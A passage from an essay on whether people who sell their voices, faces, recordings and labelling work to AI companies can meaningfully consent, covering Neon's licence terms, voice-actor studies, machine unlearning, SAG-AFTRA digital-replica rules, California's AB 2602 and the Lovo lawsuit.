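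A signature on a form like that is weak evidence of consent if the signer cannot afford to lose the job. By Wertheimer's test, though, a company does not coerce workers if it only stops offering tasks to those who opt out. It would coerce them if it threatened to keep money they had already earned. A manager who demands sex in return for a job also coerces the applicant, who is entitled to fair consideration without it.

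Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he spent eight hours a day labelling pornography. He then worked a second job, exchanging sexual messages with strangers who thought they were talking to a chatbot or one of its invented characters. After months of this he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and he stopped working for AI companies. He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Koebler reports that the workers it represents often earn "just a few dollars a day".

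Asia's story shows that a worker can leave, but may put up with a lot of harm first. The association's president, Joan Kinyua, is also a former labeller, who started in 2017, according to WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*. People who lead campaigns have probably had worse experiences than most, or are at least more willing to talk about them. Koebler also met a Nairobi taxi driver who said he did data labelling, apparently on the side.

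### How many workers are in each situation

None of these surveys asked people what they would do if data work disappeared. The best available guide to their alternatives is whether data work is their main income and what they spend the money on. The last column of this table is a rough estimate based on the other two columns.

| Country | Data work is the main income | Earnings go mostly on necessities | Probably a chosen side job |
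|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 31% | 20% | 70–80% |
| Brazil | 34% | 34% | 50–65% |
| Venezuela | 75% | 68% | 25–30% |

The Brazilian estimate is lower than the first two columns suggest because 28% of respondents had not yet earned enough to spend. Among those who had, nearly half spent the money on necessities. Even 50% may be too high, given how little their households earned.

It is hard to tell data workers who have no other income from those whose other work pays less. In Argentina, unemployed people who relied mainly on data work made up only about 6% or 7% of the sample. Some students relied on it too, but their families may have supported them. In Venezuela, 44% had a job or worked for themselves outside the platforms. Since 75% relied mainly on data work, at least 19%, and possibly far more, had other work that paid them less.

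Sama's workers had ten-hour days, so almost none of them can have treated the work as a side job. The trial suggests that many would still have earned something without it, though less. The American figures are too imprecise for a useful estimate of how many workers needed the money. The 25% on public assistance presumably did, and many of the 86% who worried about their bills may have too. UCLA Anderson Review describes another survey of platform workers, in which about 60% did such work alongside something else, though the researchers did not aim for a representative sample.

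The findings depend partly on how the researchers found people. The American survey circulated through social media and worker networks after union members had tested it, so it probably reached more people with grievances than a random sample would have. Posada's online groups would have missed people who tried a platform for a week and gave up. At Sama, the company arranged most of the interviews, which probably favoured workers with fewer grievances. The complaints about pay and insecurity there are more convincing because even workers invited by managers made them. Tubaro and colleagues did not recruit through unions or campaigns, so their figures are the best guide to how many people depend on the work. But their respondents answered a long questionnaire for a small fee, so the sample may have over-represented people who needed the money.

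Posada, Quijano and Tubaro's *How do platforms pay data workers?* avoids most of these problems by using payment records for every Venezuelan in a programme that the platform Remotasks ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Many participants began it as a sideline and came to rely on it as their main income. Yet most spent little time on it, and a few people did most of the work. If other platforms are similar, a survey that counts each worker equally will understate how much of the data comes from people who depend on the pay.

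### From labelling to selling recordings

Almost all these findings concern labelling, rating or moderating. Tubaro and colleagues count reading a sentence aloud for a recording as data work, but they do not report on it separately. AWU-CWA and TechEquity mention that workers occasionally contribute their own data. No comparable study has asked people who sell recordings of their voices, faces or homes whether they could afford to refuse.

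Some of the evidence about other data workers still applies to people who sell their voice or likeness. A Venezuelan who needed dollars for food in 2021 would have needed them just as much if the platform had asked for her voice. The two groups also overlap. Molina and colleagues interviewed a young Argentine who filmed his face for a German client and did other small tasks online. Where recording is one of many tasks on a platform, people may fear losing other work if they refuse it.

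But people who sell recordings may be poorer or richer than labellers. Labelling requires a computer, a decent connection and often some English, and 63% of the Venezuelans surveyed had a university degree. Garland makers in a Bengaluru market can wear a camera while they work without any of these, so the labelling studies may understate need among people like them. The studies may overstate need among Americans who sell their phone calls to Neon or their browsing data to Verb, because at least some of them probably just want spending money.

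Pay rates for labeling do not carry over to recording work either. A newcomer at Sama earned roughly 75 cents an hour in 2023, while Objectways now pays a housewife in Chennai more than two dollars an hour to film herself slicing mangoes. The higher rate does not mean she could refuse the work, but it weakens any assumption that recordings always sell on worse terms than labels.

Dependence also works differently when someone sells a licence only once. Rani N., who films herself folding towels, is in much the same position as a labeller, because she needs the studio to hire her again tomorrow. The woman in the invented case will be paid once, so she has less reason to fear suspension or the bench. A company that never plans to hire her again has little power over her after the sale, apart from what the licence gives it.

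## What sellers can understand and what they can take back

Neon's licence gives the company broad rights. An engineer who sells phone calls for fun accepts the same terms as someone who needs the money for rent. If neither can tell what those terms allow, or undo the sale later, their consent may not hold for a reason unrelated to poverty.

### Neon's licence, word by word

On its App Store page, Neon promises users, "We anonymize everything". The licence is less reassuring. According to heise online, which examined the terms soon after the app's launch, users grant Neon all of the following:

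| Term | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Worldwide | Neon can use or sell the recordings in any country, including those where the caller could hardly take anyone to court. |
| Exclusive | Only Neon can license the recordings. The caller cannot sell them to anyone else. |
| Irrevocable | Neon keeps its rights if the caller changes her mind. |
| Transferable | Neon can hand the whole licence to another company, such as one that buys Neon. |
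| Sublicensable | Neon can keep the licence and also let any number of customers use the recordings. |
| Royalty-free | Neon owes the caller nothing more, however often it sells the recordings. |
| Derivative works | Neon can edit the recordings or make new material from them. |

An irrevocable licence can run for a fixed term, but one with no end date has much the same effect as a perpetual licence.

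Neon says it sells the data to AI companies for training and testing their models. But the licence also lets it perform the recordings in public, in whole or in part and in any medium, and heise online found no promise to keep them secret or use them only for AI. On those terms, Neon could put a caller's argument with her sister in an advert. It may never want to, but a caller who relied on the sales pitch would not know she had permitted it.

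Under the exclusive term, a caller who gets 15 cents a minute from Neon cannot sell the same call to someone else for a dollar a minute. If she had already sold a recording elsewhere, she would be liable to Neon.

Lawyers could argue about whether a synthetic voice is a derivative work of a phone call, but that might not help the caller, because she also waives any claim over what Neon or its customers generate from her recordings. Courts do not enforce every waiver, but the terms send disputes to private arbitration and forbid users from suing as a group. A caller can opt out of arbitration by mailing a letter to an address in New York within 30 days.

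Neon's privacy policy also lets it refuse a request to delete data when the law allows, as Malwarebytes pointed out, and a caller who dislikes a new use of her data has to notice it and opt out. If she deletes the app but doesn't close her account, Neon can still record her when another user calls.

A reader could look up all these words but could not find out who will hold the recordings in ten years. Even Neon did not know some of the risks at launch. Its founder, Alex Kiam, told Aiello that the company had not tested whether outsiders could break into its systems before a reporter did so.

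A person can validly consent despite this kind of uncertainty if she knows roughly what range of uses she is agreeing to. The Common Rule for American research allows people to give "broad consent" to later studies that nobody has designed yet, and researchers may keep their data indefinitely. But the researchers must describe the types of research they might do and the types of institution that might receive the data. Neon's licence lets it pass recordings to anyone for use in any medium, which gives the seller very little idea of how her recordings might be used.

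### What happened to 20 voice actors

Professional voice actors have worked under broad licences for longer than Neon's callers have. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 of them in the United States for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*. All 20 made their living mainly from voice work and had 4 to 20 years' experience. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered auditions, contracts, AI and misuse. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

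Five of the 20 actors said they had heard their auditions in released work they had not been hired for. In all, at least nine described a specific case of someone using their voice in a way they had not agreed to or expected. These figures can't be treated as a rate for the profession, because the actors were not a random sample and people with a story to tell may have been keener to talk about AI. The study's list of 16 incidents repeats several events and includes scams that actors feared but had not experienced.

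The individual cases are more useful because they went wrong in different ways. One actor described an audiobook contract that allowed the publisher to replicate narrators' voices. The clause was in an exhibit that the publisher signed but, according to the actor, narrators never saw, so they did not consent to replication, however well they were paid. Another actor understood the risk and refused it through a "No-AI" clause in a video game contract, but the developers never saw the clause and synthesised the actor's voice anyway.

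The closest case to a perpetual licence involves a man who recorded the original male voice for a large technology company's voice assistant. He got a fee for one session and a yearly payment for not working for competitors. His contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting his voice to others. It turned up in explainer videos, commercials and a video game, and people kept asking if he had done a hotel advert in Berlin. He said he had since negotiated higher pay, but the study's list of incidents records the attempt as a failure.

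He plainly agreed to be the voice of an assistant. His agreement to the hotel advert, if it was his voice, is much weaker, because a contract that covers "unknown" technology gives the person signing almost no idea of what is likely to happen. It resembles Satz's case of a seller who could not have known what she was taking on. A defender of the company could reply that he consented to all of this by accepting that wording, and that although he now regrets signing without a lawyer, people are bound by plenty of contracts they regret. Nothing in his account suggests that he was poor.

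### What a recording reveals

Infopackets' *App Pays Users to Record Their Voice Calls* explains that a recorded phone call captures both what people say and how they say it, so developers could use it to train a chatbot or a synthetic voice. Neon's promise to anonymise calls mainly covers what people say. Software can remove a caller's name and phone number from a recording, but her voice remains and can identify her.

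Sharma and colleagues note that even when a trained actor plays different characters, machines can often detect part of the same underlying voiceprint, and that someone could identify an "anonymous" speaker by comparing recordings. One actor described the contractual problem by saying, "We have signed away the right to the performance and not the voice print." But a buyer who receives the performance also receives the voiceprint.

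A long interview can reveal opinions that the speaker never expressed. The computer scientist Joon Sung Park and his colleagues had 1,052 Americans give two-hour interviews, then used a language model to simulate each person. They tested the simulations on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations' 85% accuracy is relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If a woman repeated 80% of her answers, a simulation with 85% relative accuracy would match 68% of her answers.

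Simulations given only people's demographic details scored about 70% on the same measure. The interview added about 15 percentage points, so most of the accuracy did not depend on it. In the example, the interview would raise the share of matching answers from 56% to 68%. If the woman refused to be interviewed, she would withhold only that difference, though it would probably be larger if her views were unusual for someone of her age and background.

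Later papers disagree about how well such simulations capture individuals. Park's team revised its paper in 2026, and the new title includes the phrase "general-purpose simulation of individuals", according to the references in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026). *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer personas still don't reproduce the individual faithfully. Both can be partly right, because a simulation that gives the most common answer to every question will match many people without capturing much about any of them. Park's test covered questionnaires and short tasks, so it did not show that a friend would mistake the simulation for the person, or that the simulation would keep up as the person's views changed.

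The seller can decide which questions to answer in the interview, but not which ones a buyer later puts to the simulation. An accurate simulation can reveal her views on subjects she chose not to discuss, while an inaccurate one may lead the buyer to attribute views to her that she doesn't hold.

Verb, the marketplace for phone data, sells records of what people do rather than what they say about themselves. These records are sometimes called cognitive traces because they show what people pay attention to and how they make decisions. Verb's sellers know the tracker is running and get paid, unlike the Muse users whose brain recordings Interaxon used for AI without telling them. Cyrus Beschloss, Verb's chief executive, told Axios that people would use Verb to sell something "we've given away for free" for decades.

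Verb gives sellers much better control than Neon does over what they share and with whom. But its data categories describe only what the tracker collects, not what a buyer can work out from it. A woman who shares only her shopping data may still reveal that she is pregnant and, if the log shows times, that she has stopped sleeping well.

Records of skilled work could show even more about how a person thinks. EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, which takes its headline from WIRED, describes the demand for these records. A chain of drafts and emails can show how an engineer found a fault, including the ideas she abandoned. It also contains messages from colleagues who have not sold anything.

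### The right to withdraw

People in medical studies can leave at any time without penalty, and American researchers must tell them so before they join. But researchers may keep and analyse data they collected before a participant left, according to 2010 guidance from the US Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the Common Rule.

Neon's callers have something similar, since they can close their accounts and stop making recordings. But stopping helps them less than it helps a volunteer in a drug trial, who mainly wants to be able to refuse the next dose. A caller's main risk comes from recordings that other people already have, which closing her account doesn't affect.

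It is also unclear which data sellers would count as research participants. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, defines participants as living people who provide or contribute information to researchers. This is broader than the Common Rule's definition because the information need not be about them. McKee sees a strong case for including crowdworkers. He also argues that researchers should tell people they are contributing to AI, because many may not want to support it. Kirubakaran wore a camera in a factory without knowing that the footage would train robots.

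Like Hawkins and Mittelstadt, McKee found that AI papers often don't report consent. He used a language model to check conference papers based on original human data. About 44% of the NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 reported consent, compared with under 3% of those from 2021 to 2023 at AAAI, another large AI conference.

### Deleting a file and changing a model

A company can delete a recording if it knows where all the copies are. Under a licence like Neon's, the company's customers, or their own customers, may hold some of the copies. Sharma and colleagues conclude that once voice data is in models and has spread across platforms, it is "nearly impossible to trace or retract". Their conclusion is true of some uses but too pessimistic about others.

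Park's simulations are fairly easy to undo. His team gave an existing language model the transcript of a person's interview and asked it to answer as that person would. The interview did not change the model, so deleting every copy of the transcript ends the simulation. A company can also completely delete a synthetic voice built from one woman's recordings. In both cases, the obstacle to withdrawal is the contract.

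A recording is much harder to remove from a general model trained on thousands of people. Each training example slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, and later examples adjust the same weights again. By the end, no particular set of weights contains the woman's recording, so an engineer cannot find and remove it.

The only sure way to remove a seller's data from a trained model is to train the model again without it, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Researchers in machine unlearning look for cheaper methods. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data among several separate models and combining their answers. If the data were split equally among 20 models of the same size, a company deleting one file would retrain only the model that had used it, at about a twentieth of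 the cost. But each model learns from less data and may perform worse, and a developer has to choose this design before training begins.

Other methods adjust a finished model so that it no longer appears to contain certain information. They require less computing power but are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested several such methods on language models. Those designed to preserve the model's general abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place. The researchers then stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. The figure rose to 83%, which suggests that the methods had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

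That experiment used text, so the numbers may differ for speech. But it shows why a seller should be wary of a promise to remove her from a model. The company might test the model and wrongly conclude that no trace of her remains. She would be even less able to check, because she can't see the weights or the training data.

For many sellers, though, removal from a general model matters less than it seems. If a speech recogniser trained on 100,000 hours of audio, one woman's hour was 0.001 per cent of the total, and she would notice no difference if it were removed. Removal also would not stop anyone from imitating her, because some current systems can copy a voice from a short clip even if they never trained on that speaker. She would gain more from having every copy of the recording deleted. If she objects to helping AI companies at all, however, only retraining the model without her recording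 would fully address her objection.

An irrevocable sale can still be valid. People who sell a house or donate a kidney cannot reverse the decision if they later regret it, but they know fairly precisely what they are giving up. Someone who sells the use of her voice, likeness or thinking may be unable to predict how it will be used. If the licence is revocable, she can correct a mistake when she discovers it, but otherwise her consent has to rest on what she understood at the start.

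Narrower permissions help if someone enforces them. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) reports that some Chinese platforms let people license their faces for AI-generated dramas and specify what sort of content they will appear in. A seller can understand a rule like "no adverts" much better than a licence for any use. However, *AI dramas need actors* (Vargas, 2026) warns that contracts may offer little protection once a likeness has left the marketplace. Similarly, a voice actor in the American study said he could not check whether clients kept to their agreements about audio files "unless I catch it in the wild".

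### Why need makes these problems worse

An ordinary person's face can fetch about 100 yuan, or $15, for a single short video. Xiao Lin, a 25-year-old who looked into selling hers, told Li she decided against it because of security concerns. The woman in the invented case is offered the same sum for an hour of her voice, but if she refuses, she will be $3 short of what she needs that day.

A seller's need gives her less reason to ask questions, because an answer is useful to her only if it might change her decision. Suppose she were financially secure, would license her voice for no less than $40 and had an offer of $42. She would refuse if she learned anything that made the licence seem more than $2 worse, so she would have good reason to ask who else might use her voice. Now suppose she is in need and would accept as little as $5. If she is offered $15, only news that made the licence seem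 more than $10 worse would change her mind, and she can guess that most answers wouldn't.

Asking also costs her more. If she spent a day looking into the company, she would lose $5 in casual work, and the company might record someone else in the meantime. Paying a lawyer $200 for an hour to explain the contract would take 40 days of her casual earnings.

She may therefore sign without asking about the licence, and that may be sensible. Even a clear-headed person in her position would know less about it than a financially secure seller, because the knowledge is less useful to her and harder for her to get. This explanation doesn't depend on poverty clouding her judgement, for which the evidence is weak.

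The voice actors show the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that newcomers with few resources tended to accept unclear terms even though they feared misuse. The actor who voiced the assistant now has an agent, and the two of them turned down a television job when the client refused to confirm that it would not use his voice for AI. An actor who had no agent and needed the money for rent might not have asked for that assurance.

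A company can make it easier for sellers to find out who may use the recording and whether they may copy the voice by explaining this in plain words before anyone signs. It is harder to give a seller a reason to care about this while she is short of money. A cooling-off period won't help much if the company delays payment until it ends, because she needs the $15 today. If the company pays at once but requires her to repay the money when she cancels, she will probably have spent it.

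A right to end the licence later without repaying the money would work better. She could buy food now and reconsider the licence in a month when she can afford to refuse. The company could keep any model it had already trained, but it would have to delete the recording and could not sell it to new customers or use it to build a copy of her voice. A buyer that wanted her speech only to train a recogniser would lose very little.

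## What digital-replica contracts require

American actors already have something close to a right to reconsider after they have spent the money they were paid. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, which represented more than 150,000 television and film actors, went on strike in 2023, partly over digital replicas. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024), Hollywood studios had proposed that performers consent at "initial employment" to the use of their replicas. The union feared that studios would then reuse its members' voices, faces and movements without paying them again. The timing matters because an actor who refuses when she is hired may lose the whole job, while one who refuses a later use loses only the fee for that use.

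### One consent for each use

The contract that settled the strike covers three kinds of replica, which SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* describes:

- An employment-based replica is one that a producer makes with a performer's help, for instance by scanning her, while she works on a film or series.
- A background actor replica is the equivalent for extras.
- An independently created replica is one that a producer uses in a film the performer did not work on and did not help to make it for. She may already have had it made and be licensing it out.

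A wholly synthetic character that resembles nobody recognisable is not a replica, and the contract has separate rules for it.

A producer who wants to scan an actor must normally tell her at least 48 hours beforehand. She must consent to both the making of the replica and its use. Before she agrees to a use, the producer must give her a "reasonably specific description" of it in a clause that stands out from the rest of the contract and that she signs or initials separately. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, predicts that an arbitrator would not accept a vague description.

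When producers hire someone, they cannot collect consent for future projects. They have to ask again before each new use. The main exception is a set of films, such as a trilogy. A producer may ask for consent to all of them at the start, but only if it identifies each film, describes each use and employs the actor on every one.

The employer still owns the replica. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains that the union won the consent requirement as an exception to the employer's rights under copyright law. The company can keep the material indefinitely, as it could under a perpetual licence, but the actor can veto new uses. By the time the producer asks for her consent, she will know more about what replicas can do.

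That second chance is valuable because people's views change as the technology does. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers, but no actors. One Canadian software engineer was fairly comfortable with AI training on his code while the tools were weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job prospects. A company that asked him only once would have got a yes that he might not give five years later.

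The 2023 contract let producers use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking. Producers might also have avoided its rules by building a replica from ordinary footage rather than a scan. The next contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, addresses both gaps. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), it gives replicas made without a scan the same protection as others, and requires consent for dubbing with a replica in films that start shooting from July 2027. A producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but doesn't have to volunteer it. Members approved the contract with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported.

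### Pay for work the performer did not do

The film and television contract ties pay to the work a replica replaces. The producer has to estimate in good faith how many days the actor would have spent filming the scenes in person. Suppose an actor earns $2,000 a day and films for two days, and her replica does work that would have taken her another three. She gets $10,000, as if she had filmed for all five days. The producer cannot use the replica to cut her wages, though it may save on sets and travel.

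Other SAG-AFTRA contracts use different units. The union's commercials contract counts adverts, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). Its video-game agreement counts lines of generated speech, at about ten words a line, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*.

| Where the employer uses the replica | Minimum pay |
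|---|---|
| Same film or series, principal performer | The days she would have worked, at her own daily rate or the union's, whichever is higher |
| Same film or series, background actor | Nothing beyond the pay for making the replica |
| Different film or series | Negotiable, but no less than the union's daily rate |
| Advert | One and a half session fees, plus the usual fees for use |
| Video game, generated voice | One session fee for every 300 lines |

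However, if an actor's fee for an hour of television covers six days' work and she films for only three, the producer can use her replica for the other three without paying more. Producers may not use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring them, though background actors look badly treated in the table.

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract set no minimum pay for independently created replicas. The 2026 contract sets the minimum at the daily rate and adds residuals, which actors are paid when a film or show is reused. Video-game companies can still negotiate the price of these replicas freely, according to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025).

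The video-game agreement, which members ratified in July 2025, also covers characters whose lines are generated as the player talks to them. Nobody can describe in advance everything such a character will say. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that employers must instead tell performers whether they plan to generate speech in real time, and whether the work will involve content such as profanity or racial slurs. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. This partly addresses the complaint of the voice actor who could check on his clients only by chance.

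### When a replica changes hands

Under the 2026 film and television contract, a producer that transfers a replica remains responsible for how the new owner treats it. The producer is released only if the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner promises in writing to follow the same rules. Neon's licence, by contrast, lets the company transfer its rights to anyone.

The contracts give actors much less protection against AI training. Many actors wanted SAG-AFTRA to stop studios from training AI on their work, but the union told them in 2023 that it could not win a ban in that round of bargaining and that no other Hollywood guild had won one. In 2026 it won a requirement that studios notify it when they are paid to license performances to an outside company for training a commercial generative AI system, and meet to discuss the deal if the union asks. The actor gets no veto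 and no guaranteed share of the money.

Outside Hollywood, many buyers of voice recordings want speech for training and have no interest in imitating a particular speaker. The strongest protections that performers have won cover digital replicas, so they may never apply to people who sell their voices to these buyers.

### When California voids a replica clause

A union contract binds only the employers who sign it. California has tried to extend some of its protection to everyone else. The California Legislature's *AB-2602 Contracts against public policy* (2024) applies to a contract between an individual and anyone who pays for their personal or professional services, so it can cover a freelance narrator as well as a film star. It makes a clause unenforceable for new replica performances recorded from January 1, 2025 if three things are all true:

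- The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a document the person signed or initialled, nor a union whose contract expressly deals with replicas.

A company can keep its clause enforceable in either of two ways. It can describe the uses properly, and the clause then binds even someone who had no help. Or it can contract with someone who has a lawyer or a suitable union, and then even a vague clause can be enforceable. The second option seems to assume that a lawyer will either get the clause narrowed or make sure the client is paid for leaving it broad. That is reasonable for an established actor, but someone who cannot afford a lawyer is protected only by the requirement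 to describe the uses.

A vague clause can also be enforceable even if the person had no lawyer, as long as the uses fit the contract and the "fundamental character" of what the person recorded. A publisher could probably use a narrator's replica to correct a mispronounced name in her audiobook, but would have more trouble defending a political advert in her voice.

When the law voids a digital-replica clause, the rest of the contract stands. The company keeps the original recording, and the performer is still bound by any promise not to license her voice to others. She could therefore stop the company from using her replica but still be unable to sell one elsewhere.

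Ash Kalra, who introduced the bill, said performers "must not be exploited or coerced" into giving up their digital rights. The California Senate Judiciary Committee was also concerned that actors were signing these rights away without understanding the consequences, and the law mainly addresses this second problem. It sets no minimum price and no maximum term. A clause that let a company use someone's replica to narrate English audiobooks forever, in return for $15, could be specific enough to be enforceable.

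New York has a similar law, and Congress is considering a broader one. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States the right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and make companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), a licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on June 24, 2026, which made it available for a vote.

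Unlike California's law, a ten-year limit would give a seller a date on which she could refuse to renew, though ten years is still a long time to be bound by a bad decision.

### Flat fees and unlimited scripts

Performers outside these contracts sometimes get large offers. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* describes a job listing for an unnamed technology company's AI project that offered up to $80,000 for 19 hours' work. A national advertising campaign for a big brand might pay $6,000, so an actor would need more than 13 of those to earn as much. Even an actor who dreaded being cloned might find such an offer hard to refuse, and Al and colleagues worry about large incentives for this reason.

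Most people who license their likeness get far less. Companies that sell AI avatars pay an actor at most a few thousand euros for about half a day of filming in front of a green screen. Customers then type whatever they want the avatar to say. The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), an AFP report, describes three actors who were unpleasantly surprised by the results.

Adam Coy, a 29-year-old actor and director in New York, sold a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000. A few months later, his partner's mother found videos in which his avatar claimed to be from the future and warned of disasters. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, discovered social media videos that presented him as a surgeon and a gynaecologist, recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. His contract prevented him from having the videos taken down.

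Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, signed a three-year contract with the avatar company Synthesia for €4,600, or about €4.20 a day. He was sleeping on a friend's sofa at the time. "I don't have rich parents and needed the money," he said. Somebody then used his avatar to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who had taken power in Burkina Faso in a coup. Synthesia said a few videos had got past its moderators because of a gap in its rules on political content, and it had since introduced new procedures.

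The three seem to have objected mainly to what their avatars said, not to the price. Coy called the pay "decent money for little work", and Lee said he would have been fine with a nice advert. A higher fee would not have solved the problem, but a contract like SAG-AFTRA's might have. Coy's contract banned only pornography and the promotion of alcohol and tobacco, so the company could allow anything else. SAG-AFTRA's terms require the producer to describe the intended use and get fresh consent for anything outside that description. Under those terms, the company would have needed Coy's consent to use his avatar for prophecies of doom, and he probably would not have given it.

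An avatar company would find such terms difficult to meet, since its many customers write the scripts. But it could describe categories of use, as video-game employers do for real-time speech, and ask actors separately about politics, health claims and fictional roles. It would probably lose some customers, and might pay actors less as a result.

Coy also suggested that need had affected his decision, saying that if he had been more successful, he might have been able to have "the ethical conversation with myself" about whether he was crossing a line. He had also misunderstood the deal, at first thinking he would become an animated avatar. The Star presents him as one of several people who rushed to make quick cash and struggled to fully understand what they were signing. A specific description of the uses would probably have corrected his mistake, but it would not have made the $1,000 easier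 to turn down.

### The two actors who sued Lovo

The professional voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage did set limits on the use of their voices. In 2019 and 2020, clients on the freelancing site Fiverr hired them and said the recordings were solely for internal and academic research. The clients turned out to work for Lovo, which sells AI voices. As Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) recounts, the actors allege that Lovo used the recordings to train its voice generator and then sold clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Customers used the clones in podcasts and advertisements.

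In July 2025 a federal court in New York decided which of their claims could go forward.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Allowed |
| New York's right of publicity, which bars commercial use of a person's voice without permission | Allowed |
| New York's consumer protection law | Allowed |
| Copyright, for playing Sage's actual recording to investors and on YouTube | Allowed |
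| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to try again in more detail |
| Copyright, for the clones | Dismissed, because copyright does not cover imitation of a voice |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed, in most cases because other claims covered the same ground |

The court had not yet decided whether the allegations were true, but it accepted that a few Fiverr messages, together with the site's terms of service, could form a binding contract limiting what Lovo could do. This is encouraging for freelancers, who rarely have anything more formal. The two actors also benefited greatly from asking what the recordings were for. If they had accepted a licence like Neon's, they would have had no broken promise to sue over, and Lovo could have argued that they had authorised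 the clones.

If their account is right, Lehrman and Sage consented to research, and Lovo used their voices for something else. That would be wrong whether or not they needed the money, as with the face scans in Atlanta.

Need may matter more to whether a person can enforce the limits. On May 27, 2026, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and a trustee sells what it owns. The court paused the lawsuit the next day, less than three weeks before a hearing on Lovo's latest attempt to have it dismissed. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure presumably leaves out anything Lovo might owe the actors. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* adds that the filing is still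 listed as one in which creditors can expect little or nothing, and that the lawsuit will probably not proceed.

About six years after the recordings, the actors had won an important preliminary ruling but, as far as the court record shows, no money. If a producer misuses a SAG-AFTRA member's replica, the member can ask the union to pursue a grievance instead of finding a lawyer, though the union warns that bankruptcy may complicate a grievance too.

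### Whether a worker can refuse

Under SAG-AFTRA's consent rules, a producer can still refuse to hire an actor who will not agree to a replica, as the union told members in its 2024 bulletin. Producers also made scans a condition of work before 2023, but they were less open about it and sometimes did not tell actors until they were on set. Now an actor learns about the scan in time to decide whether she wants the job, but that does not make her any more able to turn it down if she has rent to pay and no other offers.

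Kyi and colleagues found the same difficulty among people with steadier work. Almost all interviewees wanted companies to ask before training AI on what they had made. All wanted to be paid for it, although many employees thought their salary was enough while they still worked at the company. But several employees doubted that being asked would mean much. "We can't really tell them they can't use our code for training," said one engineer at a large company. Kyi and colleagues concluded that where work is scarce and pay is falling, the freedom to say no "may exist only in theory", and the threat of unemployment may in effect coerce workers.

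Wertheimer would call this coercion only if the employer had no right to dismiss or turn away someone who refused. An employer that owns its workers' code may not need their consent, and some interviewees thought it didn't. The result is better evidence for Olsaretti's view, since it describes people who would agree because they would otherwise lose their income. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and Fiverr, and most interviewees were employees predicting what would happen if they refused rather than describing a refusal they had made.

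Actors are in a similar legal position to those engineers, because a studio owns what it films. Their veto over later uses comes from a contract they won together. Very few of the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed belonged to a union.

A strike lets actors refuse together what they could not risk refusing alone, since a studio can replace one actor much more easily than all of them. Replicas can weaken a strike, because a studio with enough of them could keep working without the actors. The 2023 film and television contract let a producer use a replica during a strike if the actor had already consented to that use. The video-game agreement lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike, according to TRT World. The 2026 film and television contract bars producers from using replicas during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.

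Collective refusal can mean a long wait, however. The video-game strike lasted nearly a year, and the performers with the least savings would have found that hardest. Collective refusal also depends on workers who know each other, share an employer and have skills that are hard to replace, and people who sell phone calls through an app have none of these advantages.

### The voice seller on union terms

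Suppose a company wants the woman in the invented case to record her voice so that it can make a digital replica. It offers her $15 for a perpetual licence covering any use.

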